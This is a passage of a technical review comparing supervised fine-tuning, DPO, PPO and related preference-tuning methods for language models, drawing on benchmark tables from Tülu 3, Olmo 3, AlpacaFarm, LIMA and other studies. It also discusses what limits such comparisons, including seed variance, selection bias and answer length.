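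| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

On average, the gains from DPO and reinforcement learning overlap little, with DPO adding 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it. The overlap is larger on AIME 2025, where reinforcement learning reduces DPO's contribution from 5.1 points to 1.8, and on LiveCodeBench, where it falls from 7.3 to 2.7. On IFEval, the entire gain comes from reinforcement learning. Each row comes from a single evaluation run, so gaps of a point or less mean little.

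The "RL" rows also involve quality judgements. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning includes chat prompts, for which a Qwen model scores the answers, so a developer who skipped DPO would still be training partly on a language model's scores.

Reinforcement learning can also reverse the gains from preference tuning. Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 69.1 on AlpacaEval after SFT and 78.6 after DPO. Its score fell to 74.2 in the first release, then to 69.1 in version 3.1, which followed a much longer run of reinforcement learning. Over the same run, its IFEval score rose to 93.8. Comparing only the SFT and final versions on AlpacaEval would hide the gain from DPO and its later loss.

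In Apertus, DPO came after reinforcement learning and still raised the average score on the benchmarks used in development by 5.5 points at 8B and 5.9 at 70B, more than reinforcement learning had added. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, places RLHF last of eight stages, after several rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, code and tool use, and reserves it for open-ended quality that no program can verify. This division seems sensible, but it puts six other kinds of training between SFT and RLHF.

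### Would better demonstrations shrink the gain?

DPO may mostly make up for weak SFT data. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of SFT data matters by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on three public mixtures with the same training settings. Across 14 benchmarks, the base model averaged 41.7. Fine-tuning raised the average to 50.3 with Tülu 3, 51.4 with the more conversational SmolTalk, and 47.7 with the older Orca. They then combined the best-rated examples from Tülu 3 and SmolTalk into a smaller set that matched or beat both on key benchmarks.

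Good curation therefore adds a few points, about as much as DPO adds on average in Tülu 3. But Djuhera and colleagues studied only SFT. Testing whether models trained on better mixtures gain less from DPO would require applying the same DPO stage to a model trained on each mixture.

The stage scores give some indirect evidence on whether SFT alone can match preference tuning in chat. Lambert and colleagues list AlpacaEval scores from 6.5 to 13.6 for 8B models trained only with SFT on four different data mixtures, none of which came close to matching preference tuning. DPO raised their own model's score from 12.4 to 33.5. Olmo 3 Think 32B, however, scored 69.1 after SFT alone, nearly the same as the Instruct model of the same size after DPO (69.7). The Think model's SFT demonstrations contained long reasoning by strong models. Its outputs were much longer, and DPO had less left to add.

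### Checkpoints built to be continued

None of these SFT models was meant to be the best possible one. Lambert and colleagues found that Tülu 3 kept improving, on average, as they added demonstrations. They stopped at 939,000 because they had set other prompts aside for preference tuning. A team that intended to release the SFT model would presumably have used those prompts for SFT, which would have narrowed the gap to the DPO model.

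Scores also vary with the random seed. The Tülu team trained its 70B SFT model with three different seeds, got averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and kept the best model. The 2.6-point spread is not far below the 3.6 points that DPO then added, so a published gain based on one run of each stage could easily be off by a point or two.

The larger bias probably comes from selection. Developers try many preference datasets and settings, score each on their benchmarks, and publish the winner, so the tables show the best result of a search rather than a typical result. The 11 early Tülu runs suggest how much the two can differ.

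Xu and colleagues guarded against this by keeping six benchmarks out of development entirely. Reinforcement learning helped about as much on these as on the development benchmarks. At 8B it added 2.0 points on both sets, and at 70B it added 2.5 points on the held-out set and 3.1 on the development set. DPO's gain was much smaller on the held-out benchmarks, falling from 5.5 points to 2.4 at 8B and from 5.9 to 0.7 at 70B. Some of that drop is expected because the six benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning and mathematics but not chat, where DPO helps most. The 0.7-point gain is still the best estimate in these reports of how much preference tuning improves skills that were not tracked during development.

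A team can also drop a stage for the wrong reason. The 8B Apertus model went through a final stage that trains it to follow the project's written charter. At 70B, the same stage seemed to hurt performance in mathematics, so the team left it out of the release. Only later did they trace the problem to a mismatch in how the two runs had split text into tokens.

Because the checkpoints are public, other researchers can run tests that the developers never optimized for. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows Olmo and Apertus models across training stages, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces another full set of SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning checkpoints. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base, SFT and "aligned" versions across seven model families. Its "aligned" group includes DPO models, RLHF models and one model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, so a difference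 between its SFT and aligned models is not always due to preference tuning.

The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 comparisons don't include stage-by-stage scores for closed models. The Tülu 3 results list only the final model's score on each benchmark for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that no developer had released the post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

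## PPO and DPO compared from the same supervised model

The open recipes show what one preference stage did for one model, but they don't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data. Ivison and colleagues measured both effects in 2024 by starting every run from the same SFT model. They trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets, then compared DPO with PPO on five of them. The best dataset gave an average score 9.5 points above the worst, while switching from DPO to PPO added 0.7 points on average.

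These results clearly show that preference tuning can improve an SFT model if the preference data are good. The evidence that PPO outperforms DPO is much weaker. PPO's advantage is small, requires more compute, and depends on the reward model, the task and how carefully the developers tune PPO.

### One SFT model, 14 preference datasets

The starting model was Tülu 2 13B, which the Allen Institute for AI had made by fine-tuning Llama 2 on demonstrations. The team ran 11 benchmarks, grouped them into six categories and averaged the category scores. The table omits the reasoning and coding categories, but the average includes them.

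| Training after SFT | Factual knowledge | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| DPO, AlpacaFarm (human labels) | 55.3 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| DPO, Chatbot Arena 2024 | 55.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| DPO, HH-RLHF | 54.7 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback (fine-grained) | 55.3 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
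| PPO, UltraFeedback (fine-grained) | 56.0 | 71.5 | 91.8 | 54.4 | 62.2 |

People labelled the first three datasets, including HH-RLHF, Anthropic's large collection of judgements about helpful and harmless answers. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated answers from 17 models on several qualities. The "fine-grained" version ranks answers by the average of those ratings.

Factual knowledge barely changed: scores on MMLU, the only knowledge benchmark, stayed between 54.7 and 55.7 across all 14 datasets. The largest gains were in truthfulness and instruction following, where the best models scored more than eight points above the SFT model.

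Leaked test questions probably don't explain the gain in truthfulness. UltraFeedback originally included questions from TruthfulQA, the benchmark behind the truthfulness score, but the team used a release without them, and training on 811 of those questions alone slightly lowered the score. The gain in instruction following is harder to interpret, because two of its three benchmarks are versions of AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4 also labelled UltraFeedback. The model may have partly learned to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

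Three datasets, all with human labels, left the model worse overall than SFT alone: AlpacaFarm and the 2023 and 2024 sets from Chatbot Arena. The 2024 Arena set lowered the overall score most, but nearly all of the drop came from safety, which fell by 34 points and took 5.6 points off the six-category average. Without safety, the model averages 50.2, slightly above the SFT model's 49.8. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena volunteers prefer more toxic answers. The safety category also tests whether a model refuses the right requests, so the volunteers may instead have disliked refusals.

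### Human labels against GPT-4's

Ivison and colleagues conclude that synthetic preference data generally work better than human-labelled data. The four best results come from synthetic sets or HH-RLHF, which is far larger than most. But the datasets differ in prompts, answers and size as well as in who judged the answers.

AlpacaFarm offers the closest comparison because it released one set labeled by humans and one labeled by GPT-4. The human set gave an average of 56.2 and the GPT-4 set gave 56.9. That gap is small, and the GPT-4 set had twice as many pairs.

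Size also matters for UltraFeedback, which has 60,908 pairs. In an appendix, the team trained on three subsets of 10,000 pairs each. The average score was 57.3 with answers from strong models, 58.1 with answers from middling models and 57.5 with answers from weak models. HelpSteer, a human-labelled set of 9,270 pairs, gave 58.0, so human labels did as well as GPT-4's at roughly equal size.

In both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the judge scored qualities such as helpfulness separately instead of giving only an overall score. This may be why HelpSteer nearly matched HH-RLHF, which has 17 times as many pairs. Within UltraFeedback, however, ranking answers by the separate scores instead of GPT-4's overall score raised the average only from 60.3 to 61.0.

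The three subsets also suggest that the answers need not be very good. Pairs from the weakest models, such as Alpaca 7B and Pythia 12B, worked as well as pairs from GPT-4 and its nearest rivals. The model seems to have learned mainly from the choice between the two answers, which fits the later results with Olmo 3.

### PPO's lead over DPO

For the PPO comparison, the team cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs to save compute. The paper therefore contains two DPO scores for some datasets, and only the one from the reduced dataset is comparable with the PPO score.

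| Dataset | DPO, full dataset | DPO, same size as PPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 57.8 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 58.1 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 59.2 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (fine-grained) | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

With equal data, PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets. DPO appears to win on three of them if its scores come from training on the full datasets, but that comparison is unfair because it gives DPO more data than PPO. It does suggest that where more labelled pairs are available, training DPO on all of them can help as much as switching to PPO.

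The 0.7-point lead is small next to the 6.3-point gap between the best and worst of these datasets, probably because both algorithms learn from the same judgements. If raters favour unsafe answers, PPO's reward model will learn to score them highly, and PPO will train the model to write them. With the Arena data, PPO lost less safety than DPO but still scored below the SFT model.

Ivison and colleagues report that the lead is statistically significant, and a paired t-test on the five gaps gives a p-value of about 0.04. But scores vary between runs. An appendix lists a PPO run with the same setup as the UltraFeedback run in the main comparison. It averages 61.7 instead of 62.2, a difference equal to most of PPO's average lead.

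PPO's lead also varies by skill. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety comes entirely from the Arena data, where it scored 12 points higher, while the two scored about the same on the other four datasets. PPO models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems far more often than DPO models, which may explain part of the lead in reasoning.

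PPO takes considerably longer to train than DPO. On UltraFeedback, a PPO run took three days on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, after about ten hours of training the reward model. DPO took nine hours on a cluster of the same size or smaller. Generating new answers took up more than 95% of PPO's time. Generating them in larger batches, so that some came from a slightly outdated version of the model, cut training to a fifth of the time but lowered the average score from 61.7 to 61.1, almost exactly DPO's score.

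### Why better reward models helped mainly in mathematics

With PPO, unlike DPO, a developer can keep the same language model and train it with a better reward model. The team tried two improvements to the reward model, increasing its size from 13B to 70B and training it on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs. They evaluated each reward model directly with RewardBench, which measures how often it scores the better answer higher in pairs where the better answer is known, and with best-of-16, which uses it to choose among 16 answers from the SFT model.

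| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16, gain over SFT | GSM8K after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

All three improved reward models did better in the direct tests, but only the 70B model trained on UltraFeedback raised the average after PPO, by 0.6 points. Most of that came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the score rose by five points. (The SFT model had scored 46.0.)

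The best-of-16 results suggest why mathematics benefited. Choosing answers with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model instead of the 13B one raised the GSM8K score from 60.5% to 67.0%, but raised the original AlpacaEval score only from 91.6% to 92.6%. Apparently, a small reward model can learn most of GPT-4's preferences in chat answers, but recognizing a correct solution takes a more capable model.

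The benefit of a good reward model also depends on the prompts used in PPO training. PPO with a 70B reward model reached 62% on GSM8K when the prompts were GSM8K's own training questions. Smaller reward models did poorly on prompts unlike those in their training data. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general set did not improve overall performance, even with the larger reward models.

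AlpacaEval 2 alone would have been a poor guide to when to stop PPO training. When the team continued its best PPO run for three passes over the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising, but IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, peaked halfway through the first pass, and GSM8K peaked at the end of it.

The team then repeated the recipe on Llama 3 8B. The SFT model averaged 61.3, DPO 64.1, PPO with an 8B reward model 64.9, and PPO with a 70B reward model 65.8. The paper's text says that DPO did better than PPO, but this is probably a slip, since the scores contradict it. One PPO run, which used the 70B reward model and the extra mathematics and coding prompts, averaged only 58.9, below the SFT model, and its reasoning score dropped by 18 points.

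### What tuning changed for PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that PPO often loses to DPO in academic comparisons because researchers haven't tuned it well. They started with a standard version that updates the model on 64 answers at a time, and made three changes:

- They rescaled the advantages within each batch. An advantage measures how much better an answer did than the value model expected, and rescaling keeps the updates at a steady size.
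- They used much larger batches, so that each update averages over more answers.
- They let the reference model in the KL penalty slowly follow the model in training. The penalty then limits how fast the model changes more than how far it ends up from the SFT model.

Each row in the next table adds one change to the row above. The dialogue column gives the average score from a reward model not used in training. The programming columns show how many problems from the APPS dataset the model solved with five attempts.

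| | Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | Introductory programming | Competition programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Standard PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Tuning PPO made little difference in dialogue, where standard PPO already achieved nearly all of the gain. In programming, standard PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model, but tuned PPO solved more than the SFT model.

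The programming experiments used no preference judgements, however, so they provide only limited evidence about learning from them. PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise, much like the verifiable rewards in Tülu 3. PPO also did not always beat SFT. With a 7B model, tuned PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems and SFT solved 30.0%.

DPO did badly on these tasks. On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, the SFT model solved 15.2%, the PPO model 22.4% and the DPO model none, because it wrote mostly meaningless fragments. A model trained with several rounds of DPO on its own programs solved only 3.2%.

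The two findings are easiest to separate in the dialogue experiment, where PPO and DPO were both clearly better than SFT alone and the choice between them mattered much less. With GPT-4 as judge and ties counted as half a win, DPO's win rate against the SFT model was 68.5% and PPO's was 72.5%. PPO's win rate against DPO was 56%.

The comparison also depends on how DPO is set up. Xu and colleagues trained an SFT version of Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset. The SFT model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time, and plain DPO raised that only to 55.4%. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised it to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe, or both safe, brought it to 95.8%. Four rounds of DPO on newly generated answers reached 99.9%, slightly above PPO's 99.5%, though PPO's answers were more helpful.

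Ivison and colleagues used only the first of the three changes in their PPO runs, keeping batches of 64 and a fixed reference model. More tuning might therefore have widened PPO's lead over DPO in coding. The dialogue results give little reason to expect the same on general chat, and PPO did no better than DPO in Tülu 3's later test.

### When the two methods should differ

PPO and DPO start from the same objective, so why should their results differ at all? One reason is that the DPO loss covers only the answers in the dataset. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. The SFT model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C, and the dataset contains one judgement, that A is better than B. For this pair the DPO loss becomes

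$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the tuned model's probabilities for A and B. The loss is as low as possible whenever $b$ is zero, even if $a$ is only 0.1 and the remaining 0.9 goes to C, which nobody has judged. PPO can't end up there, because the KL penalty on an answer the SFT model never writes would be infinite. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the case is extreme. But it shows where the probability can go when DPO makes both the winning and the losing answer less likely.

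Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyse the question more generally in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They first assume unlimited preference data and perfect training, and ask whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the language model can represent the ideal distribution of answers.

| | Reward model flexible enough | Reward model too limited |
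|---|---|---|
| Language model flexible enough | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Language model too limited | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

If only the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimizes a distorted score, while DPO learns from the judgements directly. If only the language model is too limited, RLHF learns the right reward and then finds the best behaviour the language model can produce, while DPO finds the language model that best predicts the judgements, which may not be the one with the highest reward. Training DPO on fresh samples doesn't always eliminate this difference in reward.

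With limited data, RLHF can have another advantage. A reward model only has to score a finished answer. A DPO model has to set the probability of every token, and the right probability for an early token depends on how good all the possible continuations are. That is a more complicated thing to learn. Shi and colleagues construct a task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward. After $n$ comparisons, the errors in the learned reward shrink roughly as

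$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k \log d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, DPO needs about 14 times as many comparisons as the reward model to reach the same error. The reward model is this efficient only with an estimation method that is hard to compute. With a practical method, its guaranteed error falls much more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons. The task also uses answers of only two tokens, so the factor of 14 can't be assumed to hold for chat models.

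The team tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model. RLHF outperformed DPO when they froze half of the language model's layers, and DPO trained on fresh samples outperformed RLHF when they restricted the reward model instead. Across datasets of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the reward model began to predict preferences better than DPO as the data shrank.

Ivison and colleagues' results fit the theory fairly well. When the reward model was the same size as the language model, PPO led DPO on UltraFeedback by 1.2 points with Llama 2 and 0.8 with Llama 3. With a 70B reward model, the leads grew to 1.8 and 1.7. The programming results also fit, since passing a test is a nearly perfect reward. The results for reward models trained on the mixture fit less well, because those reward models scored higher in the direct tests but produced slightly worse language models.

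### Newer models and curated preference data

Tülu 2 is an old model, so the pattern might not hold for stronger ones. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on eight newer SFT models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five public preference datasets and the same training settings throughout. They did not test PPO.

The best of the five datasets, the Tülu 3 preference mixture, raised all eight models' average scores across 14 benchmarks by 1.3 to 4.3 points. Preference tuning usually helped with the other datasets too, but five of the 40 combinations of model and dataset scored below the SFT model, all of them with two small SmolLM models.

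The gains by skill were also similar, except in reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Tülu 3 preference data raised MMLU by only 1.2 points, but TruthfulQA by 9.9 and IFEval by 7.9. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 12.1 to 22.7, whereas the gains in reasoning in 2024 had been much smaller. The newer dataset includes many more mathematics prompts, which may explain the larger gain.

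Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, its scores matched the labels for only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the mismatched labels are probably wrong, but the reward model is also sometimes wrong, and many pairs contain two responses of nearly equal quality. The team then selected pairs by prompt quality, reward score and task type to build UltraMix, which has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the Tülu 3 set. All eight models scored higher with UltraMix than with the Tülu 3 set. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 56.0 with UltraMix, 54.0 with the Tülu 3 set and 50.1 after SFT alone.

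That two-point improvement is probably slightly inflated. The first version of UltraMix beat the Tülu 3 data by only 0.2 points. The team then looked at which benchmark scores had suffered, added pairs for those skills and tested again on the same benchmarks.

In an appendix to their earlier study of SFT data, Djuhera and colleagues applied the same DPO stage to two Llama 3.1 8B models, one trained on Tülu 3's demonstrations and the other on SmolTalk's. The SmolTalk model was better after SFT, but DPO added about 1.6 points to each, so better demonstrations did not leave less for DPO to add in this comparison. Their later study found a gain of 3.9 points for Tülu 3 with the same base model, demonstrations and preference data. Training settings or evaluation details can apparently more than double the measured benefit of preference tuning.

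### Fresh samples or a different loss?

PPO differs from DPO mainly in its loss and in training on fresh answers from the current model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of these differences by running DPO on answers from more and less recent versions of the model. They compared DPO with GRPO, a variant of PPO that replaces the value model with comparisons among several answers to the same prompt. A reward model scored the chat answers, and a program checked the math answers.

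| Training method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| DPO, answers from the starting model only | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, answers from the current model | 83.1 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, answers from the current model | 75.2 | 58.1 |

Most of the gap disappeared when DPO used fresh answers, and DPO scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval. The answers didn't have to be completely fresh, since DPO scored 81.6 on AlpacaEval when the model that wrote them was updated only every ten training steps. PPO's lead in older comparisons may therefore come more from fresh samples than from its loss. However, Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been preference-tuned, so their results do not measure what either method adds to an SFT model.

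The PPO and DPO losses still work differently. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SFT models with each method and separated the updates that make good answers more likely from those that make bad answers less likely. Together, the two kinds of update moved the model steadily towards the answers it would eventually give under DPO, but nearly cancelled out under PPO. Wang and colleagues interpret this cancellation as a way to keep the model exploring alternatives. Adjusting the strength of the negative updates during training improved both methods.

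Small changes to the DPO loss seem to matter less. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5B Qwen 2.5 model on GSM8K with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds each. After correction for multiple tests, no variant was statistically significantly better than ordinary DPO. The best variant led by four points and still fell short of the threshold, so the result does not prove that the methods are all equal.

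The ranking also changed with model size. SimPO, a DPO variant that corrects for length and needs no reference model, scored ten points below DPO at 1.5B and two points above it at 7B. A version of GRPO beat DPO by nine points at 1.5B, but Li did not run it on the 7B model. These models, too, had gone through instruction tuning, and the preference pairs came from their own answers to GSM8K problems.

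Even among models of the same size, the choice of method mattered mainly on the benchmark used for training. The 1.5B models differed by up to 19 points on GSM8K but by only about half a point on MATH. Part of the GSM8K spread came from whether a model wrote its final answer in the required format, so the highest-scoring algorithm may not have improved mathematical ability the most.

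## Giving supervised training the same data or budget

In chat and summarization, SFT usually still does worse than preference tuning, at least when it learns from the same pairs or from more demonstrations of the same kind. It does much better with small sets of very good demonstrations, and on school mathematics the better method depends on the size of the model. Apparently nobody has yet compared the two methods by spending the same amount on written demonstrations as on human comparisons of answers, a test OpenAI could not afford in 2020.

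### Training on the preferred answers only

Preferred-FT, the supervised alternative to DPO that needs the least compute, fine-tunes on the chosen answer in each pair and ignores the rejected one. Using the comparisons from OpenAI's summarization study, Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO, PPO and Preferred-FT from the same 6B SFT model, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat the Reddit users' summaries about 61% of the time, and PPO's did so 57% of the time. Preferred-FT did not do significantly better than the SFT model it started from.

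Volunteers also compared summaries from the DPO and SFT models with the PPO model's. They preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time and the SFT model's 43%. By the odds conversion, DPO would beat SFT about 65% of the time, but that estimate could be well off because there were only 122 responses for the SFT model.

Why does Preferred-FT gain so little from the same judgements? Suppose an SFT model gives only two answers to a prompt, A and B, each half the time, and raters prefer A 73% of the time. If the model writes two samples, they will be A and B half the time, A twice a quarter of the time, and B twice a quarter of the time. The share of A among the winning answers is

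$$0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.73 \approx 0.62$$

so a model that imitates the winners perfectly will write A 62% of the time instead of 50%. PPO and DPO aim for a much larger change. Their ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and a 73% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds in favour of A become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1.

Preferred-FT can catch up with DPO if it is repeated. If the new model writes fresh samples and raters judge those too, the share of A rises to 72% after a second round and 82% after a third. Part of DPO's advantage over a single round of Preferred-FT may therefore come from moving the model further, apart from anything it learns from the rejected answers.

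For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model to start from, so they made one, Preferred-FT, by fine-tuning Pythia 2.8B on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF. They then ran DPO on it with the same preference pairs. DPO beat the preferred answers and did about as well as taking the best of 128 samples from Preferred-FT. The DPO stage used no new labels, so its gain came from using the existing labels differently or from the additional training.

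### AlpacaFarm: selected samples and five times the demonstrations

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared a wider range of methods in *AlpacaFarm* and had people judge the results. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. The resulting SFT model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 other instructions, and crowdworkers chose the better one. PPO could also use 20,000 unlabeled instructions.

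In the final test, crowdworkers compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

| Method | What it used besides the first 10,000 demonstrations | Win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10,000 pairs and 20,000 unlabelled instructions | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 10,000 pairs, for the reward model | 50.7% |
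| Fine-tuning on the best samples | 10,000 pairs, for the reward model, and new instructions | 45.7% |
| SFT | Nothing | 44.3% |
| SFT on all of Alpaca | 42,000 more demonstrations | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers | The preferred answer from each of the 10,000 pairs | 37.9% |

The comparison with SFT on all of Alpaca is the most favorable to supervised training here, because SFT had a demonstration for every instruction that PPO used and for thousands more. PPO would still win about 64% of the time, by the odds conversion. But Davinci003 wrote the Alpaca demonstrations, so a model that imitated them perfectly would only tie with Davinci003. The result shows that more demonstrations of the same quality do not replace preference judgements, but it does not show whether better demonstrations would.

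Fine-tuning on the preferred answers made the model clearly worse than the SFT model. One possible reason is temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The crowdworkers judged answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, but the final test used 0.7, so the model may have learned from more erratic text than it would otherwise have written. The same method also lowered Olmo 3's score on every benchmark.

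Fine-tuning on samples picked by the reward model scored 1.4 points higher than SFT, which is within the margin of error. Best-of-1024 sampling with the same reward model gained 6.4 points, so the judgements contained useful information, but fine-tuning on the selected samples captured little of it. Dubois and colleagues ran only one round of this fine-tuning, whereas Meta ran several for Llama 2, with new comparisons each time.

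Even best-of-1024 gained much less than it could have. If people always agreed with the reward model, they would prefer the highest-scoring of 1,024 samples to a single sample almost every time. The two win rates in the table imply that they would do so only about 56% of the time.

AlpacaFarm also comes close to the shuffled-label test that a matched experiment would include. Besides the human labels, Dubois and colleagues trained PPO on labels from language models, and had people judge all the results:

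| Labels used for PPO | Win rate against Davinci003, human raters |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' choices | 55% |
| One consistent GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| Thirteen simulated raters, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random | 43% |
| None (the SFT model) | 44% |

With the noisy labels, PPO did no better than SFT, although it had the same extra instructions and trained on its own samples in the same way. This is good evidence that the rest of the procedure helps little unless the judgements are informative. The control is imperfect because the simulated raters' preferences also differed from the crowdworkers'.

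A preference for longer answers could in principle explain PPO's entire gain over SFT in this study. Crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and PPO's estimated win rate against SFT is 61%. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, compared with 570 for best-of-16 and 637 for PPO. (The paper labels the last figure "tokens", but the models could write at most 300 tokens.) Asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed them in one sentence, while the PPO model explained each one.

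Length probably doesn't explain why people preferred the preference-tuned model's answers, since tuning on simulated labels also made answers longer and people did not prefer those. But length can affect these rankings greatly. The crowdworkers rated the 7B PPO model above ChatGPT, which Dubois and colleagues had told to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In a separate test with no such limit and a language model as judge, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%.

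The same pool of 16 crowdworkers supplied the training labels and judged the finished models. Unlike the SFT models, the preference-tuned models had therefore been trained on their raters' preferences.

### A thousand good demonstrations

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tested how well SFT works with very few, carefully chosen examples. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference tuning. Of these, 750 came from websites: 400 from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 in a uniform style and took the remaining 50 from an existing dataset.

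Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's and other models' answers to 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 65% of comparisons with Davinci003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4.

These figures count ties as wins for LIMA, so they can overstate its win rate. Davinci003 won the other 35% of its comparisons with LIMA, and LIMA won more often than that, so LIMA's win rate is between 50% and 65% if each tie counts as half a win. Davinci003 was not an especially strong opponent, since AlpacaFarm's 7B PPO model also beat it.

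LIMA was built on LLaMA 65B, which may have been a better pretrained model than the one behind Davinci003. Zhou and colleagues did not apply preference tuning to LIMA, so its results do not show how much that would have added. Even so, LIMA shows that a supervised model can beat one trained with RLHF, which makes it hard to treat SFT as inherently inferior.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered. LIMA did better than a model of the same size trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, either filtered for quality and style or unfiltered, and had ChatGPT grade the models' responses from 1 to 6. Filtering raised the average grade by half a point. More varied prompts also helped, but adding more examples of the same kind did not.

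LIMA still relied on some preference judgements. The team took the highest-scoring answer to each Stack Exchange question, if it scored at least 10, and selected the fiction from Reddit's most upvoted posts. Visitors to these sites therefore helped choose more than half of the demonstrations by voting. The team also discarded Stack Exchange answers shorter than 1,200 characters, so length may have helped LIMA too.

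Another way to get better demonstrations is to have people explain what is wrong with an answer. A comparison between two answers yields at most one bit of information, but a written comment can contain much more. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote comments on 100 summaries that the 175B InstructGPT had written of Reddit posts. InstructGPT then produced 20 revisions of each summary, and a program picked the one most similar to the comment. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions.

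People preferred the new model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries and 35% for InstructGPT. When people compared the two fine-tuned models directly, they preferred the one trained on revisions 57% of the time. With only 100 test posts, the standard error is 5 points, so that lead could be due to chance.

Still, 100 comments is very little human input next to the 64,832 comparisons behind OpenAI's summarization models. But most of the skill came from InstructGPT, which wrote both the original summaries and the revisions and had already been preference-tuned. The experiment suggests that written feedback can improve demonstrations with little human input once such a model exists, but not that it can replace the preference data used to build one.

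### Equal starting points, and a reversal with size

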